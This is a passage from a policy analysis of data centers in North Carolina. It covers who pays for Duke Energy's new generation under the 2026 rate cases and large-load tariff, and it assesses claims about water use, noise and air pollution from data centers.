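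The best-known example of displacement is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. In the meantime, developers started building heavily in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Johor also had cheaper land and plenty of room, but the pause very likely sped up construction there. Like Singapore, North Carolina has neighbors that want the investment, but it has much more land, so a company willing to wait two years could still find a site.

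To measure displacement, researchers would need to follow individual projects, not just count data centers. They could start with every project for which a developer had requested power from Duke before a county's pause, then record whether the developer waited, moved the project within the state, took it out of state or canceled it. They would compare these with similar projects in counties without a pause. Duke has much of this information, but developers often request power in several places for a single project, so researchers would also need to know which requests were duplicates.

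## Who pays for the electricity

On November 16, 2026, the Utilities Commission approved special terms for data centers that buy power from Duke Energy, along with higher rates for Duke's other customers (Turner, 2026, *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan*). The terms make it harder for a data center to leave Duke with unpaid costs. But the commission hasn't yet decided how to charge for new power plants, the most expensive item.

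### How a power plant gets onto a bill

A regulated utility can't set its own prices. Duke builds plants and lines with money from lenders and shareholders, then asks the commission to let it recover the cost from customers over the life of the equipment. In a rate case, the commission decides how much revenue the company needs:

Revenue = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (rate base × allowed return)

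The rate base is the value of the plants, lines and other equipment that customers haven't yet paid off. Depreciation is the part of that value they pay off each year. The return covers the lenders' interest and the shareholders' profit.

Duke has two utilities in the state, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress. The first has a rate base of about $25.7 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *NCUC approves Duke Energy Carolinas and Progress rate settlements with 9.8% ROE* (2026), a summary of Duke's filing with federal securities regulators. The commission treats 53% of that as shareholders' money and allows a 9.8% return on it, so the company can aim for a yearly profit of about:

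$25.7 billion × 53% × 9.8% = $1.33 billion

On the same terms, each additional $1 billion of equipment adds about $52 million a year to Duke's allowed profit, an amount that shrinks as customers pay off the equipment. In UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina’s data center boom is reshaping the state’s energy environment*, Juhi Modi of the environmental group Appalachian Voices argued that this rewards Duke for building expensive projects. Duke earns less if its costs rise between rate cases, so Modi overstated her point when she also called the return guaranteed.

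The commission then divides the total among classes of customers, such as households, businesses and factories. It usually bases much of this division on how much power each class uses when demand is highest, and changing the method can move large costs from one class to another. The Public Staff estimated that a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 266, would shift at least $24.8 million a year in fuel costs from large commercial customers to households.

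The same law lets Duke charge customers every year for plants it is still building, so households may start paying for a plant years before the data center it serves opens. Before the law, Duke could charge for unfinished plants only if it showed that it needed the money to stay financially stable.

### How data centers can raise or lower other bills

A data center adds to a utility's costs, but it also adds to its sales. Suppose a utility spends $10 billion a year to sell 100 terawatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then buy another 20 terawatt-hours, and the commission averages all the costs across all the customers. In this made-up example, the result depends on what the extra power costs:

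| | Extra power costs 7.5 cents | Extra power costs 15 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| New average price | 9.6 cents | 10.8 cents |
| Data centers pay | $1.92 billion | $2.17 billion |
| Everyone else pays | $9.58 billion, or $420 million less than before | $10.83 billion, or $830 million more than before |

In the right-hand column, data centers pay the same price as other customers but still raise those customers' bills. To prevent that, the commission would have to charge data centers directly for the new plants instead of averaging the costs of old and new plants.

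At a commission conference in October 2025, Duke Energy's Michael Quinto said that rates "will go up regardless" because of inflation, but that the company could limit the increase by spreading its costs over more sales. In Duke's *Data center growth will deliver billions of dollars in customer savings* (2026), chief executive Harry Sideris promised that data centers would "yield savings for our existing customers."

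That may be true in the long run, but according to UNC Media Hub, Duke's presenters didn't expect the benefits to appear for 15 years. Duke's standard minimum contract for large customers was also 15 years, so a data center could leave at the end of its first contract, soon after the savings began. A data center that needs a new gas plant also probably costs more to serve than the current average, because customers have already paid off part of the older plants.

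Other customers can also end up paying if a data center closes early or never opens. The equipment built to serve it is then called a stranded asset, and the remaining customers cover its cost. In South Carolina, the cost of a nuclear expansion abandoned before the AI boom still made up 5.6% of Dominion Energy customers' bills in 2024.

Even a data center that completes its 15-year contract can leave power plant costs unpaid, because the plants last much longer. If customers pay off a gas plant evenly over 35 years, 57% of the cost is still unpaid after 15 years. For a nuclear plant with a 60-year life, the figure is 75%. Leah Weaver, an engineer with the Public Staff, told the commission that "people who haven't even been born yet" would be paying for such a plant.

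### What Duke expects to build

In its October 2025 draft resource plan, Duke forecast that electricity use in the Carolinas would grow by 80 terawatt-hours over the next 15 years, compared with about 10 over the previous 15. It attributed more than 85% of the forecast growth, or at least 68 terawatt-hours, to data centers. That is equivalent to a constant draw of about 7,800 MW.

Some of this demand is already under contract. On November 5, 2026, Duke said it had signed agreements for 7,800 MW of a 15,400 MW late-stage pipeline of large customers, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026). The signed total matches the 7,800 MW above by coincidence. The pipeline includes factories, and Duke also serves several states outside the Carolinas.

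The other half of the pipeline is less certain. Nick Jimenez, an attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), told UNC Media Hub that developers pitch the same project in several places at once. He said utilities have a good method for screening out duplicates, but he still considered overbuilding a serious risk. Penrod (2026) reported in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan* that the pipeline has barely changed in size since early 2026, while Duke pursues a $103 billion spending plan that relies heavily on new gas plants. Both the pipeline and the spending plan cover more than the Carolinas.

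On the same day it ruled on rates, the commission also approved the next steps in Duke's long-term plan for the Carolinas. The press release from the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) includes:

- About 3,840 MW of new gas generation between 2030 and 2033.
- Up to 2,300 MW of new solar between 2032 and 2034.
- Up to 2,700 MW of additional batteries, for as much as 5,400 MW in all by 2034.
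- Later retirement dates for some coal units.
- Up to $440 million for early nuclear development through 2028, with no decision yet to build a reactor.

NC WARN says data centers are the reason for Duke's new gas plants, while Duke says the plants will serve everyone. Duke's forecast mostly supports NC WARN, but Duke would need some of the new plants even without data centers, to replace old coal units.

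The order doesn't give Duke permission to build any particular plant, and the commission can still refuse one. In September it rejected a gas turbine because of its "staggering" cost and uncertain need, as DiGangi (2026) reported in *North Carolina regulators deny Duke Energy gas turbine request over ‘staggering’ cost*. The commission pointed to the federal pledge Duke had signed in July and found that Duke hadn't established how much the turbine was meant to serve data centers. If the commission keeps asking how much proposed plants would serve data centers, it will have some of the information it needs to charge the right customers.

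### Two rate cases

Duke Energy Carolinas applied for higher rates on November 20, 2025, and filed a settlement on July 17, 2026, according to edgar.tools' *Duke Energy Carolinas settles North Carolina rate case with 9.8% ROE* (2026). It had first asked households to pay 18% more, then 11.6%, McLaughlin reported. Attorney General Jeff Jackson refused to join the settlement because he thought the increase was still too high.

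Duke Energy Progress asked for a rate increase of $947.2 million over two years. The Public Staff supported $382.3 million, according to S&P Global's *Public Staff supports less than half of rate hike* (2026). In August the company agreed to a settlement, also signed by Walmart, that would raise rates by an average of 3.4% a year, according to Duke Energy. The commission approved this settlement and one other in November, and the new rates should take effect on January 1, 2027.

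| | Duke Energy Carolinas | Duke Energy Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Added revenue over two years | $496 million | $338 million |
| Average increase, all customers | 3.7% a year | 3.4% a year |
| Increase for a household using 1,000 kWh, 2027 | $6.53 a month | $9.62 a month |
| Further increase in 2028 | $4.66 a month | $5.89 a month |
| Total by 2028 | $11.19 a month | $15.51 a month |

Households will face larger percentage increases than the averages for all customers. The 3.7% figure for the Duke Energy Carolinas settlement includes industrial customers, and Jackson's office calculated that residential rates would rise by about 9.5% over two years. Port City Daily (2026) put the typical household bill at Duke Energy Progress at roughly $165 a month, so an extra $15.51 would raise it by about 9%.

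These increases don't measure what data centers cost other customers, because the increases also pay for ordinary grid work and other needs. The July settlement removed $173.2 million for connecting three unnamed large customers, WSOC TV reported. Duke can ask for that money in a later case, and the Public Staff kept the right to object. Both utilities may hold off on their next rate case until November 1, 2028.

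The two sides also argued over Duke's allowed return, which matters more as Duke builds more. Jackson's expert supported 7.4%, which Jackson estimated would save customers $1.37 billion over two years. SELC's clients proposed 9.1% and estimated savings of up to $280 million. The commission kept the 9.8% return from the settlements.

### From a pledge to a tariff

On July 23, Duke signed a voluntary federal pledge that calls for utilities and large customers to negotiate separate rates. Data centers would pay for the power and equipment they request whether or not they use them, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Gov Stein AG Jackson will hold Duke Energy*. The pledge also encourages data centers to make their backup generators available when demand is high.

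State officials had been working on binding terms before then. In June the Public Staff proposed minimum monthly bills, exit fees and a rule that large customers cut their use for a certain number of hours a year. A customer whose plans change "cannot simply walk away from the system," the Public Staff wrote, according to WFAE's *Consumer advocates push NC state regulators to create separate rates* (2026).

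The rule about cutting use could save the most money, because a utility builds for the few hours when demand is highest. UNC Media Hub cited a Duke University study that found large customers could free up nearly 100,000 MW nationwide by cutting 0.5% of their use. For a data center running at full power, that equals shutting down for about 44 hours a year. The rule isn't among the final terms that EconoTimes describes.

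The July settlement set up a fast process for writing a large-load tariff. The commission offered its own model tariff for comment, which put large customers in a separate class. Carolina Journal's *Duke Energy signs pledge to shield ratepayers from data center costs* reported that Jackson's office asked for a separate class for data centers at Duke Energy Progress too.

A separate class would let regulators see what it costs to serve data centers. If the commission puts them in a class with factories, it averages the two groups' costs, and a furniture plant might pay for a data center's substation. But tracking costs isn't enough to protect households. In the example above, the commission could put the data centers in their own class and still charge them $2.17 billion for power that cost $3 billion, if it kept averaging the costs of old and new power plants.

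### The October settlement

On October 6, Duke, major data center companies and customer advocates filed a settlement for the commission to adopt. It includes contracts of 10 to 15 years, minimum bills and penalties for leaving early, according to WSOC TV's *Data center settlement proposes long-term contracts and billing rules* (2026). The terms would apply to agreements signed after June 2026. If the final tariff keeps that date, earlier contracts will stay under Duke's older terms.

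Those older terms already included a 15-year minimum contract, a refundable advance payment for grid connection, and damages for ending a contract early. The settlement therefore seems to have changed the legal status of these protections more than their length or size, since Duke would need the commission's permission to alter them.

Duke Energy (2026) said the agreement "further protects existing customers." A year earlier, Duke's Jonathan Byrd had told the commission that the company's basic approach to setting rates still worked and didn't need a complete overhaul. Jimenez said Duke and the large data center companies had gone from opposing any large-load tariff to proposing one with many of the right protections, but "in forms that are far too lenient."

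SELC and its clients, including the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy (SACE), objected to the price of leaving. In Winckler's *Duke Energy proposal fails to hold data centers accountable*, SACE's Eddy Moore called it an "escape hatch" that could let a data center pay only 25% of its remaining electricity costs. The groups also said the settlement required too little money upfront for grid improvements and didn't create a separate class.

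Writing for NC WARN, Heilman (2026) argued in *Duke Energy's Latest Lie* that the settlement covered power lines and other grid equipment but left out billions of dollars for new power plants. This is the group's best point, but it is probably overstated, since a large customer's minimum bill normally includes a contribution toward power plants. Still, a minimum bill set at average prices wouldn't cover the full cost of a new plant.

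Heilman also complained that data centers would provide letters of credit instead of paying upfront. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. A large enough letter can protect other customers from a default as well as cash would. But Duke still has to finance the construction, and it earns a return on that investment until the data center's bills pay it off.

The last complaint was that the parties negotiated the tariff inside a rate case, which left out groups that hadn't joined it. Commissioner Donald van der Vaart agreed that a rate case wasn't an "adequate vehicle" for the issue.

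### What the commission changed

The commission approved a tariff for data centers that demand more than 50 MW, with a longer minimum contract above 100 MW. Greensboro's proposed pause would start at 10 MW, so the city could stop some data centers that are too small for the tariff to cover.

| Term | October settlement | November orders |
|---|---|---|
| Contract length | 10 to 15 years | At least 15 years above 100 MW |
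| Minimum bill | Required | Based on 75% of the demand in the contract |
| Grid equipment | Letters of credit, according to NC WARN | Data centers contribute to equipment built just for them and provide letters of credit for transmission upgrades |
| Leaving | As little as 25% of remaining costs, according to SACE | Possible payment for stranded power plants, with security provided in advance |
| Still undecided | | How to assign some transmission costs and calculate the payment for stranded plants |

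The payment for stranded plants partly addresses NC WARN's concern. The commission has accepted that a data center may owe something for power plants when its contract ends, and it wants security for that payment from the start. But until the commission chooses a formula, nobody can say whether the payment will cover most of the cost or very little of it. The payment also doesn't help in the case shown in the right-hand column of the earlier table, where a data center stays and new plants still raise the average price.

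*Duke Energy's N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase* (Rawe) reports that SELC's clients welcomed the tariff but disliked the orders overall. They pointed out that the tariff covers only some large customers and that the commission had in effect left data centers' fair share to be decided in a stakeholder process. If the main decisions are made in that process, who gets a seat matters as much as it did in October.

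The groups also wanted a "clean transition tariff," an optional program through which data centers could pay for their own solar, batteries and other clean power. Governor Stein had called in July for a similar program that would let data centers choose and pay for their generation. The orders didn't include one. Moore said this missed a chance to take the risk of new power plants "completely off of other ratepayers."

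These rules don't cover some data centers. The North Carolina Utilities Commission regulates three electric utilities: the two Duke companies and Dominion's Virginia Electric and Power, which serves parts of the state's northeast. Duke's tariff doesn't apply to Dominion's customers, or to a data center that buys power from a cooperative or a city utility.

Federal regulators, who oversee interstate transmission, approved Duke Energy Carolinas' transmission rules for large customers in October, Howland (2026) reported in *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*. Commissioner David Rosner called the new protections "meaningful, if imperfect" and said consumer protections were inadequate nationwide.

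### If a 100 MW data center leaves early

This example is hypothetical. A data center signs a 15-year contract for 100 MW and pays $15 a month for each kilowatt of demand. (The 15-year minimum begins just above 100 MW, so assume the company agrees to it anyway.) With a minimum bill based on 75% of its contracted demand, it owes at least:

75,000 kilowatts × $15 × 12 months = $13.5 million a year

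The company leaves after five years, with ten years of minimum bills remaining, totaling $135 million. If the October settlement lets it leave by paying 25% of that amount, as Moore described, it pays $33.75 million. That covers two and a half years of minimum bills, so other customers are protected from the remaining cost only if Duke finds a replacement customer within that time. The table is based on the assumption that the minimum bills match the cost of the equipment, and it excludes interest.

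| When a replacement arrives | Exit payment | Replacement pays | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2.5 years | $33.75 million | $101.25 million | Nothing |
| After 5 years | $33.75 million | $67.5 million | $33.75 million |
| Never | $33.75 million | Nothing | $101.25 million |

Duke could probably replace one departing data center quickly, since half of its pipeline is still unsigned. But if AI companies needed much less computing than they expected, several might close data centers in the same year, and the companies that might have replaced them would be cutting back too. Exit fees that would be enough for a single departure might then be too small.

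A data center can also stay but use less electricity than it planned. If this one drew only 40 MW, it would still pay for 75. But if Duke had built enough capacity for the full 100 MW, the data center would not pay for the other 25. How much Duke's other customers paid would then depend on whether Duke could sell that capacity to someone else.

SELC's clients would close these gaps by charging developers more upfront and more to leave. Some developers would then choose another state, including some that would have stayed and paid their bills for decades. Protecting households completely from stranded assets may therefore mean giving up some of the savings Duke promises.

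### The $50 billion estimate

According to news reports in November 2026, Governor Stein's office estimated that data centers could cost consumers $50 billion by 2050. That would average about $2.1 billion a year from 2027 through 2050. The two rate increases the commission approved in November total $834 million over two years.

A total like this is hard to interpret without its method, and a few assumptions could change it enormously:

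- **Gross or net:** The total might be everything Duke would spend to serve data centers, or only what remains after they pay their own bills.
- **How much gets built:** If half the forecast data centers never open, Duke could cancel plants it hasn't started, but customers would still owe money for the ones it had.
- **Which rules apply:** An estimate based on Duke's older contracts would miss the effect of the November tariff.
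- **Inflation:** A dollar in 2050 will buy much less than a dollar today, so a sum of future bills looks larger than it would in today's money.

Supporters of a pause shouldn't treat the $50 billion as the amount it would save until those assumptions are clear. Stein created the North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force in August 2025 to recommend ways to manage growing demand. Its *Interim Report* (2026) attributes that growth to factories and new residents as well as data centers. Its final report would be a sensible place to set out the calculation.

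Independent studies have found effects in both directions. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. Prices tended to rise less where electricity use had grown more, which supports Duke's argument about spreading fixed costs. But many utilities had spare capacity in those years, so the result may not hold once they have to build many new plants.

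Virginia's legislative research agency reported in December 2024 that data centers were covering their current costs under existing rates. But it estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040.

Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, belongs to PJM, a regional electricity market where a power shortage can raise prices for everyone almost immediately. PJM's independent monitor attributed about $9 billion of a single auction's cost to data centers. Duke's Carolinas utilities aren't part of such a market. Their customers' bills are more likely to rise gradually, over a series of rate cases, which gives the Utilities Commission more time to prevent the increases.

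### Would a pause protect customers better?

Duke's plans partly support the Center for Progressive Reform's warning about costs incurred before any protection is in place. The commission approved a 1,360 MW gas plant at Hyco Lake in October 2025, more than a year before the tariff. A Person County official had testified that available power helped attract Microsoft to the area.

But most of the new gas generation in the November plan wouldn't start running until the 2030s, and the commission still has to approve individual plants, so it has time to decide who will pay before Duke spends most of the money. If the stakeholder process takes too long, the commission could refuse further plants until it has a formula, as it refused the turbine in September. This would press Duke and the data center companies to agree without stopping every large project in the state.

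A two-year pause would give the commission more time and might persuade Duke to build less. It wouldn't decide who pays for the projects that already have contracts and permits, because House Bill 1189 would have stopped approvals for new sites without changing electricity contracts. A pause could make the problem slightly worse for a while if Duke had already started building for data centers that then had to wait.

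The pause would help most if the commission chose a weak formula or none at all, because each new data center could then add costs that last for decades. Delaying some of the data centers would limit those costs. When lawmakers return in January, they could set the commission a deadline for the formula and pause new approvals for large sites until the formula is in place.

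## Water, noise and air around a large data center

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat. The cooling method largely determines how much water the site needs and also affects the noise and the power bill.

In evaporative cooling, removing one kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 0.39 gallons of water, which the operator has to replace. A 100 MW data center that ran at full power and relied on evaporation alone would therefore lose:

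100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.39 gallons = about 940,000 gallons a day

The operator also has to drain some of the water regularly, because evaporation leaves minerals behind. But most sites need much less than this over a year, since outside air can do much of the cooling in mild weather.

A closed-loop system carries the heat through sealed pipes to outdoor equipment, where fans blow it away, and it needs little water after the first fill. The Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District (2026), which plans water supply for the Atlanta area, lists developers' requests of up to 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling and typically 5,000 to 50,000 for closed loops. The sites differ in size, but that can't explain most of a gap that large.

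However, closed loops usually need more electricity, land and money. According to the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026), a staff presentation, designs that use less water tend to use more energy, and vice versa. The difference is greatest on hot afternoons, when demand on the grid is also highest. Senate Bill 730's ban on evaporative cooling would therefore save water but add to the peak demand that Duke builds power plants to meet.

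Those plants use water too. *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them* (Hager, 2026) reported that generating the power takes more water than cooling even in Arizona, where fears about cooling water are especially strong. Nationally, power plants accounted for 211 billion of the 228 billion gallons that data centers consumed, according to University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Center for Water Policy talks about the extreme amounts of water used*. Masley, in *The AI water issue is fake*, puts the national average for power plants at 1.15 gallons per kilowatt-hour. Averages like this often include evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, so the figure for a new gas plant would be lower.

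Even at 1.15 gallons, a closed loop would have to raise a site's electricity use by about a third before the extra water used at power plants canceled out the savings. Most closed loops probably raise it by less, so they tend to save water overall, but they move some of the remaining use from a town's reservoir to the river beside a power plant. On the Yadkin, where Duke wants two new gas plants, the reservoir and the power plants could draw on the same river.

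### One to five million gallons a day

Before Alamance County's August hearing on a pause, Haw River Assembly told residents in *Protect Alamance County's Water* (2026) that a large hyperscale data center can use one to five million gallons of water a day for cooling. It compared the top figure to what a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people uses.

The claim is several years old. In a 2021 NBC News story, Venkatesh Uddameri, a water researcher at Texas Tech University, said a typical data center used three to five million gallons of water a day. The Washington Post published the range of one to five million in 2023, with the same comparison to a town. Both outlets attributed their figures to researchers, not to meter readings.

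The range of one to five million gallons a day is physically plausible. A site cooled entirely by evaporation would use that much at roughly 110 to 530 MW, a range that includes Rural Hall's 250 MW. But applying the range to every data center can greatly overstate water use. University of Tulsa's *Data centers draining resources in water-stressed communities* assumes three million gallons a day at each of 58 data centers around Phoenix, for a total of more than 170 million gallons a day. The Haw River Assembly puts the region's actual total at 385 million gallons a year, or about one million a day.

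The table compares the claim with reported use at three operating sites and with plans for three in North Carolina. The last column shows each amount as a share of the 3.8 million gallons a day that the Graham-Mebane plant produces for four towns in Alamance County.

| Site | Gallons a day | Share of Graham-Mebane's output |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Forest City (30 MW) | 11,500, average for 2024 | 0.3% |
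| Google, Lenoir | 890,000, average for 2024 | 24% |
| Google, Council Bluffs, Iowa | 3.7 million, average for 2024 | 97% |
| Edgecombe County proposal (900 MW) | 500,000, developer's estimate | 13% |
| Apex proposal (300 MW), canceled | Up to 1 million | 26% |
| Charlotte, near University Place | Up to 1.2 million in summer | 32% |
| The claim | 1 to 5 million | 26% to 132% |

The figures for Forest City, Edgecombe and Apex come from WFAE's *Data centers use a lot of water* (2026), and the Lenoir figure comes from WSOC TV. The Council Bluffs figure comes from NASUCA (2025), an association of state consumer advocates. The city staff's projection for Charlotte comes from WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026).

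Only the Iowa site falls within the claimed range on an average day, although Lenoir comes close. The range therefore describes very large sites that rely on evaporative cooling and is a poor guide to how much water an unknown developer would use. Water use also depends heavily on the design. Full evaporative cooling at the 900 MW Edgecombe site would take about 8.4 million gallons a day, which is more than the developer's estimate, so the developer must be planning a different design or have underestimated.

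Yearly averages can also make a site look easier to supply than it is. In UT Arlington's *Data center debate needs more transparency* (2026), a researcher named Islam said that newer data centers may use most of their water in one or two summer months. Such a site can appear to use a tenth as much water as an older one over the year while putting the same pressure on the system in July. The paper *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) finds that summer peaks at large sites with evaporative cooling often exceed one million gallons a day and could reach eight million at some planned sites.

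A utility has to build pipes and treatment plants to meet peak demand. Graham-Mebane may be able to treat more than 3.8 million gallons a day, but a new customer that needed another million gallons a day every July could still force an expansion. Central Pines Regional Council advises utilities to recover the full cost and use take-or-pay contracts, which resemble the minimum bills in Duke's tariff. Otherwise, households could have to pay for treatment capacity that a data center needs for only a few weeks a year.

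The industry also uses misleading figures. *Data Centers and Water Use*, a fact sheet from the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, cites a Virginia state report's finding that 83% of data centers use no more water than a large office building. But that figure includes small data centers, so it reveals little about the hyperscale sites that the October 13 groups want to stop.

The Haw River Assembly notes that North Carolina doesn't require data centers to disclose their water use, so residents mostly depend on what companies choose to publish. Utilities can also lose track of how much water a data center uses. UCLA Luskin's *Data centers water use draws community outrage* reports that a data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, used nearly 30 million gallons through two connections that nobody was properly monitoring or billing. The developer later paid nearly $150,000.

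### What goes back into the river

The canceled Apex project would have used treated wastewater, and only a third of it would have evaporated. The town's water resources director, Jonathan Jacobs, was "very firm" about saving drinking water from Jordan Lake for residents. But communities downstream rely on the wastewater that Apex returns to the river, so even treated wastewater is not surplus.

Water drained from evaporative systems contains concentrated minerals, along with chemicals that prevent corrosion and kill bacteria. Closed loops can contain similar chemicals. Samantha Krop, the Neuse Riverkeeper, told Durham County's commissioners that losing 25% of a loop's volume in a month is "not uncommon," Sound Rivers reported. For a 500,000-gallon loop, that would be only about 4,100 gallons a day. Her objection is therefore stronger on pollution than on supply, since many treatment plants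 can't remove everything in the discharge.

There is less evidence that data centers release PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals that researchers have linked to cancer and lower fertility. In an August flyer, NCEJN (2026) claimed that data centers contribute to PFAS pollution through their cooling gases, among other ways. Jonathan Kalmuss-Katz, an attorney at the environmental law group Earthjustice, told WUNC that he couldn't point to a data center that had released PFAS to a particular utility, which he blamed on a lack of disclosure. Mandatory discharge tests would show whether data centers are releasing PFAS to utilities, without a statewide pause.

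A data center that pumps groundwater heavily can pull existing contamination toward clean wells. The Haw River Assembly reports total PFAS above 3,500 parts per trillion in private wells at Swepsonville. The federal limit of four parts per trillion applies separately to two PFAS chemicals, so it can't be compared directly with that total. But the wells are plainly contaminated, and the county would need to map the pollution before it could judge how much pumping is safe.

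### The 2026 drought

The drought began in August 2025 and worsened over the winter. By early April all of North Carolina was in moderate to extreme drought, WFAE reported. A February presentation by NCEJN (2026) showed that Jordan Lake had dropped 6.5 feet since August and that local governments already had claims on 91% of its water supply. In June, Graham-Mebane Lake was down more than a foot. The city of Graham canceled a summer festival and asked residents to conserve water.

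That gave data center opponents a simple argument about fairness. The Haw River Assembly asked whether a county that wanted families to use less water should permit an industrial user nobody had studied. In May, Catawba Riverkeeper Brandon Jones warned the Charlotte city council that data centers could take too much water from the river and make it harder to respond to droughts (Drinkard, 2026, *Comments on the Charlotte Data Center Moratorium*).

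NCEJN's August flyer listed 97 of the state's 100 counties as being in drought, the same count as in its February edition, so the figure may have been out of date. One dry year also can't show that a river is too small for a data center. Still, a data center may operate for decades, so a utility should plan for several droughts as bad as this one. Assistant State Climatologist Corey Davis expects more abrupt swings between very wet and very dry periods, which make it harder for reservoir operators to know how much water to hold back.

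The Haw River Assembly suggests requiring data centers to cut their water use during declared droughts. Some sites could do this by switching to dry cooling, but they would draw more electricity, probably in hot weather when Duke has the least to spare. A closed-loop cooling system avoids most of this problem because it never needs much water.

### The World Resources Institute report

The World Resources Institute's report for Charlotte outlines the known impacts of data centers and what other local governments have done about them, and assesses some of the environmental impacts specific to the city. Based on the City of Charlotte's description, the report appears to review existing evidence more than it presents new measurements.

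The August staff presentation outlines the findings the city was working from, without crediting the institute. AI data centers pack more power into each rack than ordinary cloud data centers, so they need different cooling. Noise depends on the site's design and surroundings. Waste heat can measurably warm the immediate area. These conclusions are reasonable, but they don't establish how many decibels or gallons the council should allow.

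That work was still unfinished in the fall. Staff needed to research cooling standards and ways of verifying capacity, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026) reported that they also wanted time to work on air pollution monitoring and noise limits. Other towns can use the report's evidence, but they will still have to set their own numerical limits.

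### Noise

Most of the constant noise comes from cooling fans, pumps and chiller compressors. Backup generators are louder but usually run only during tests and power outages. A closed-loop site can be noisier than an evaporative one because it needs more fans, so a rule that saves water may increase noise.

Local noise rules generally use A-weighted decibels, or dBA, a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound because human ears are less sensitive to it. The scale is logarithmic, so ten identical machines are 10 decibels louder than one, which most people hear as about twice as loud. In the open, the sound of a single machine falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

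NCEJN's flyer puts cooling systems at 85 to 95 dBA, well above World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines, but doesn't give the distance, which is needed to estimate what a neighbor would hear. A chiller that measured 90 dBA at 10 feet would measure about 56 dBA at 500 feet with nothing in the way, and ten of them would measure about 66. The WHO's 2009 guideline for Europe recommends no more than 40 decibels outside homes at night. Noise from one chiller would fall to that level at about 3,200 feet, or somewhat closer once the ground and air absorb some of the sound.

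Based on those numbers, the 500-foot radius in Senate Bill 730's sound study is too small. A larger setback would help, but it is expensive because each additional 6-decibel reduction requires doubling the distance. Quieter fans, walls and enclosures can reduce noise as much on less land. A decibel limit at the property line lets the developer choose among these methods.

A dBA limit can miss the low hum that people near data centers complain about. The dBA scale subtracts about 26 decibels from the actual level of a deep hum at 63 hertz. Low-pitched sound also passes through walls more easily. The dBC scale subtracts almost nothing at 63 hertz, so a county could set limits in both dBA and dBC. Charlotte's staff are considering how to cover humming in the city's noise ordinance, which already sets decibel limits and has stricter rules near schools, houses of worship and medical facilities.

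Zoning can keep the noise away from homes, which was part of Kasey Moraveck's case for heavy industrial districts in Northampton County, Atwater reported. In Alamance County, commissioner Sam Powell said that newer data centers have better soundproofing. The Haw River Assembly replied that, if so, a noise standard would not burden a good operator.

The health claims vary in strength. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* lists headaches, stress and disrupted sleep, and links them to heart risks. Researchers have good evidence that nighttime noise disturbs sleep, but most of it comes from people living near roads, railways and airports, and a data center's steady hum may affect people differently. NCEJN's warning about hearing damage is much less plausible for neighbors than for people working beside the machines.

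### Diesel generators and gas turbines

To provide constant service, a data center needs enough backup power to run the whole site. A 100 MW site could need about 40 large diesel generators. They emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles that can reach deep into the lungs.

The type of engine matters a great deal. Federal standards allow large emergency generators to emit about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour, while the strictest standard for large generators allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides. If the whole 100 MW ran for 50 hours in a year, the emissions would be:

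- **Ordinary emergency engines:** about 35 tons
- **Engines meeting the strictest standard:** about 4 tons

Developers need an air permit for a large set of generators. The Department of Environmental Quality issues most of these permits, but Mecklenburg, Forsyth and Buncombe counties run their own programs. A site that could emit 100 tons of a major pollutant a year also needs a federal operating permit, so developers often accept a limit on running hours to stay below that amount. Federal rules allow generators to run up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance and don't cap their hours during outages.

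Using the generators to help the grid when demand is high, as the federal pledge encourages, might reduce the need for new power plants. But the generators would then run on hot summer days, when smog is usually worst.

The most alarming health estimates come from Virginia, which has about 10,500 data center generators. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech estimated that the exhaust triggers about 14,000 asthma episodes a year. They assumed that the generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow, though the generators could run much more or less than that implies. They then used a federal model, rather than patient counts, to estimate where the pollution goes and how many people it affects. An episode in such a model is closer to a day of symptoms than a new diagnosis.

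The Haw River Assembly also cites an estimate of $53 million to $99 million a year in health costs from fine particles in Loudoun County, based on permitted emissions, which are usually much higher than actual ones. All these estimates are for the densest cluster of data centers in the world. They show what can happen when many sites with ordinary diesel engines open near one another, but they don't predict the effects of a single site in Forsyth or Stokes County.

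On-site gas turbines are a bigger concern because they may run all year. The AI Now Institute describes a supercomputer facility that operated 35 turbines without pollution controls or adequate permits. The facility is xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. The company treated the turbines as temporary, and the county later issued a permit for 15. In North Carolina, permanent turbines need an air permit before construction, and a large enough set must use the best available pollution controls. A company that generates power mainly for itself generally has to report the plant to the Utilities Commission but doesn't need the commission's approval.

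Charlotte's staff say local governments can't set their own air pollution standards without state or federal authorization, but the city is considering a rule that would allow fossil-fuel generation only for emergencies and testing. Durham County's pause has an exception for small buildings, but they must have closed-loop cooling and backup generators that don't run on diesel.

### Which harms can rules deal with?

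Rules for each site can prevent most of the harms that neighbors experience directly, so the state doesn't need to limit the number of data centers to prevent those harms.

| Harm | What a site standard can do | Where a limit on the total matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water | Closed loops prevent most of it | Several evaporative sites on one river or small utility |
| Polluted discharge | Testing, treatment and limits on chemicals | A river that already carries a lot of pollution |
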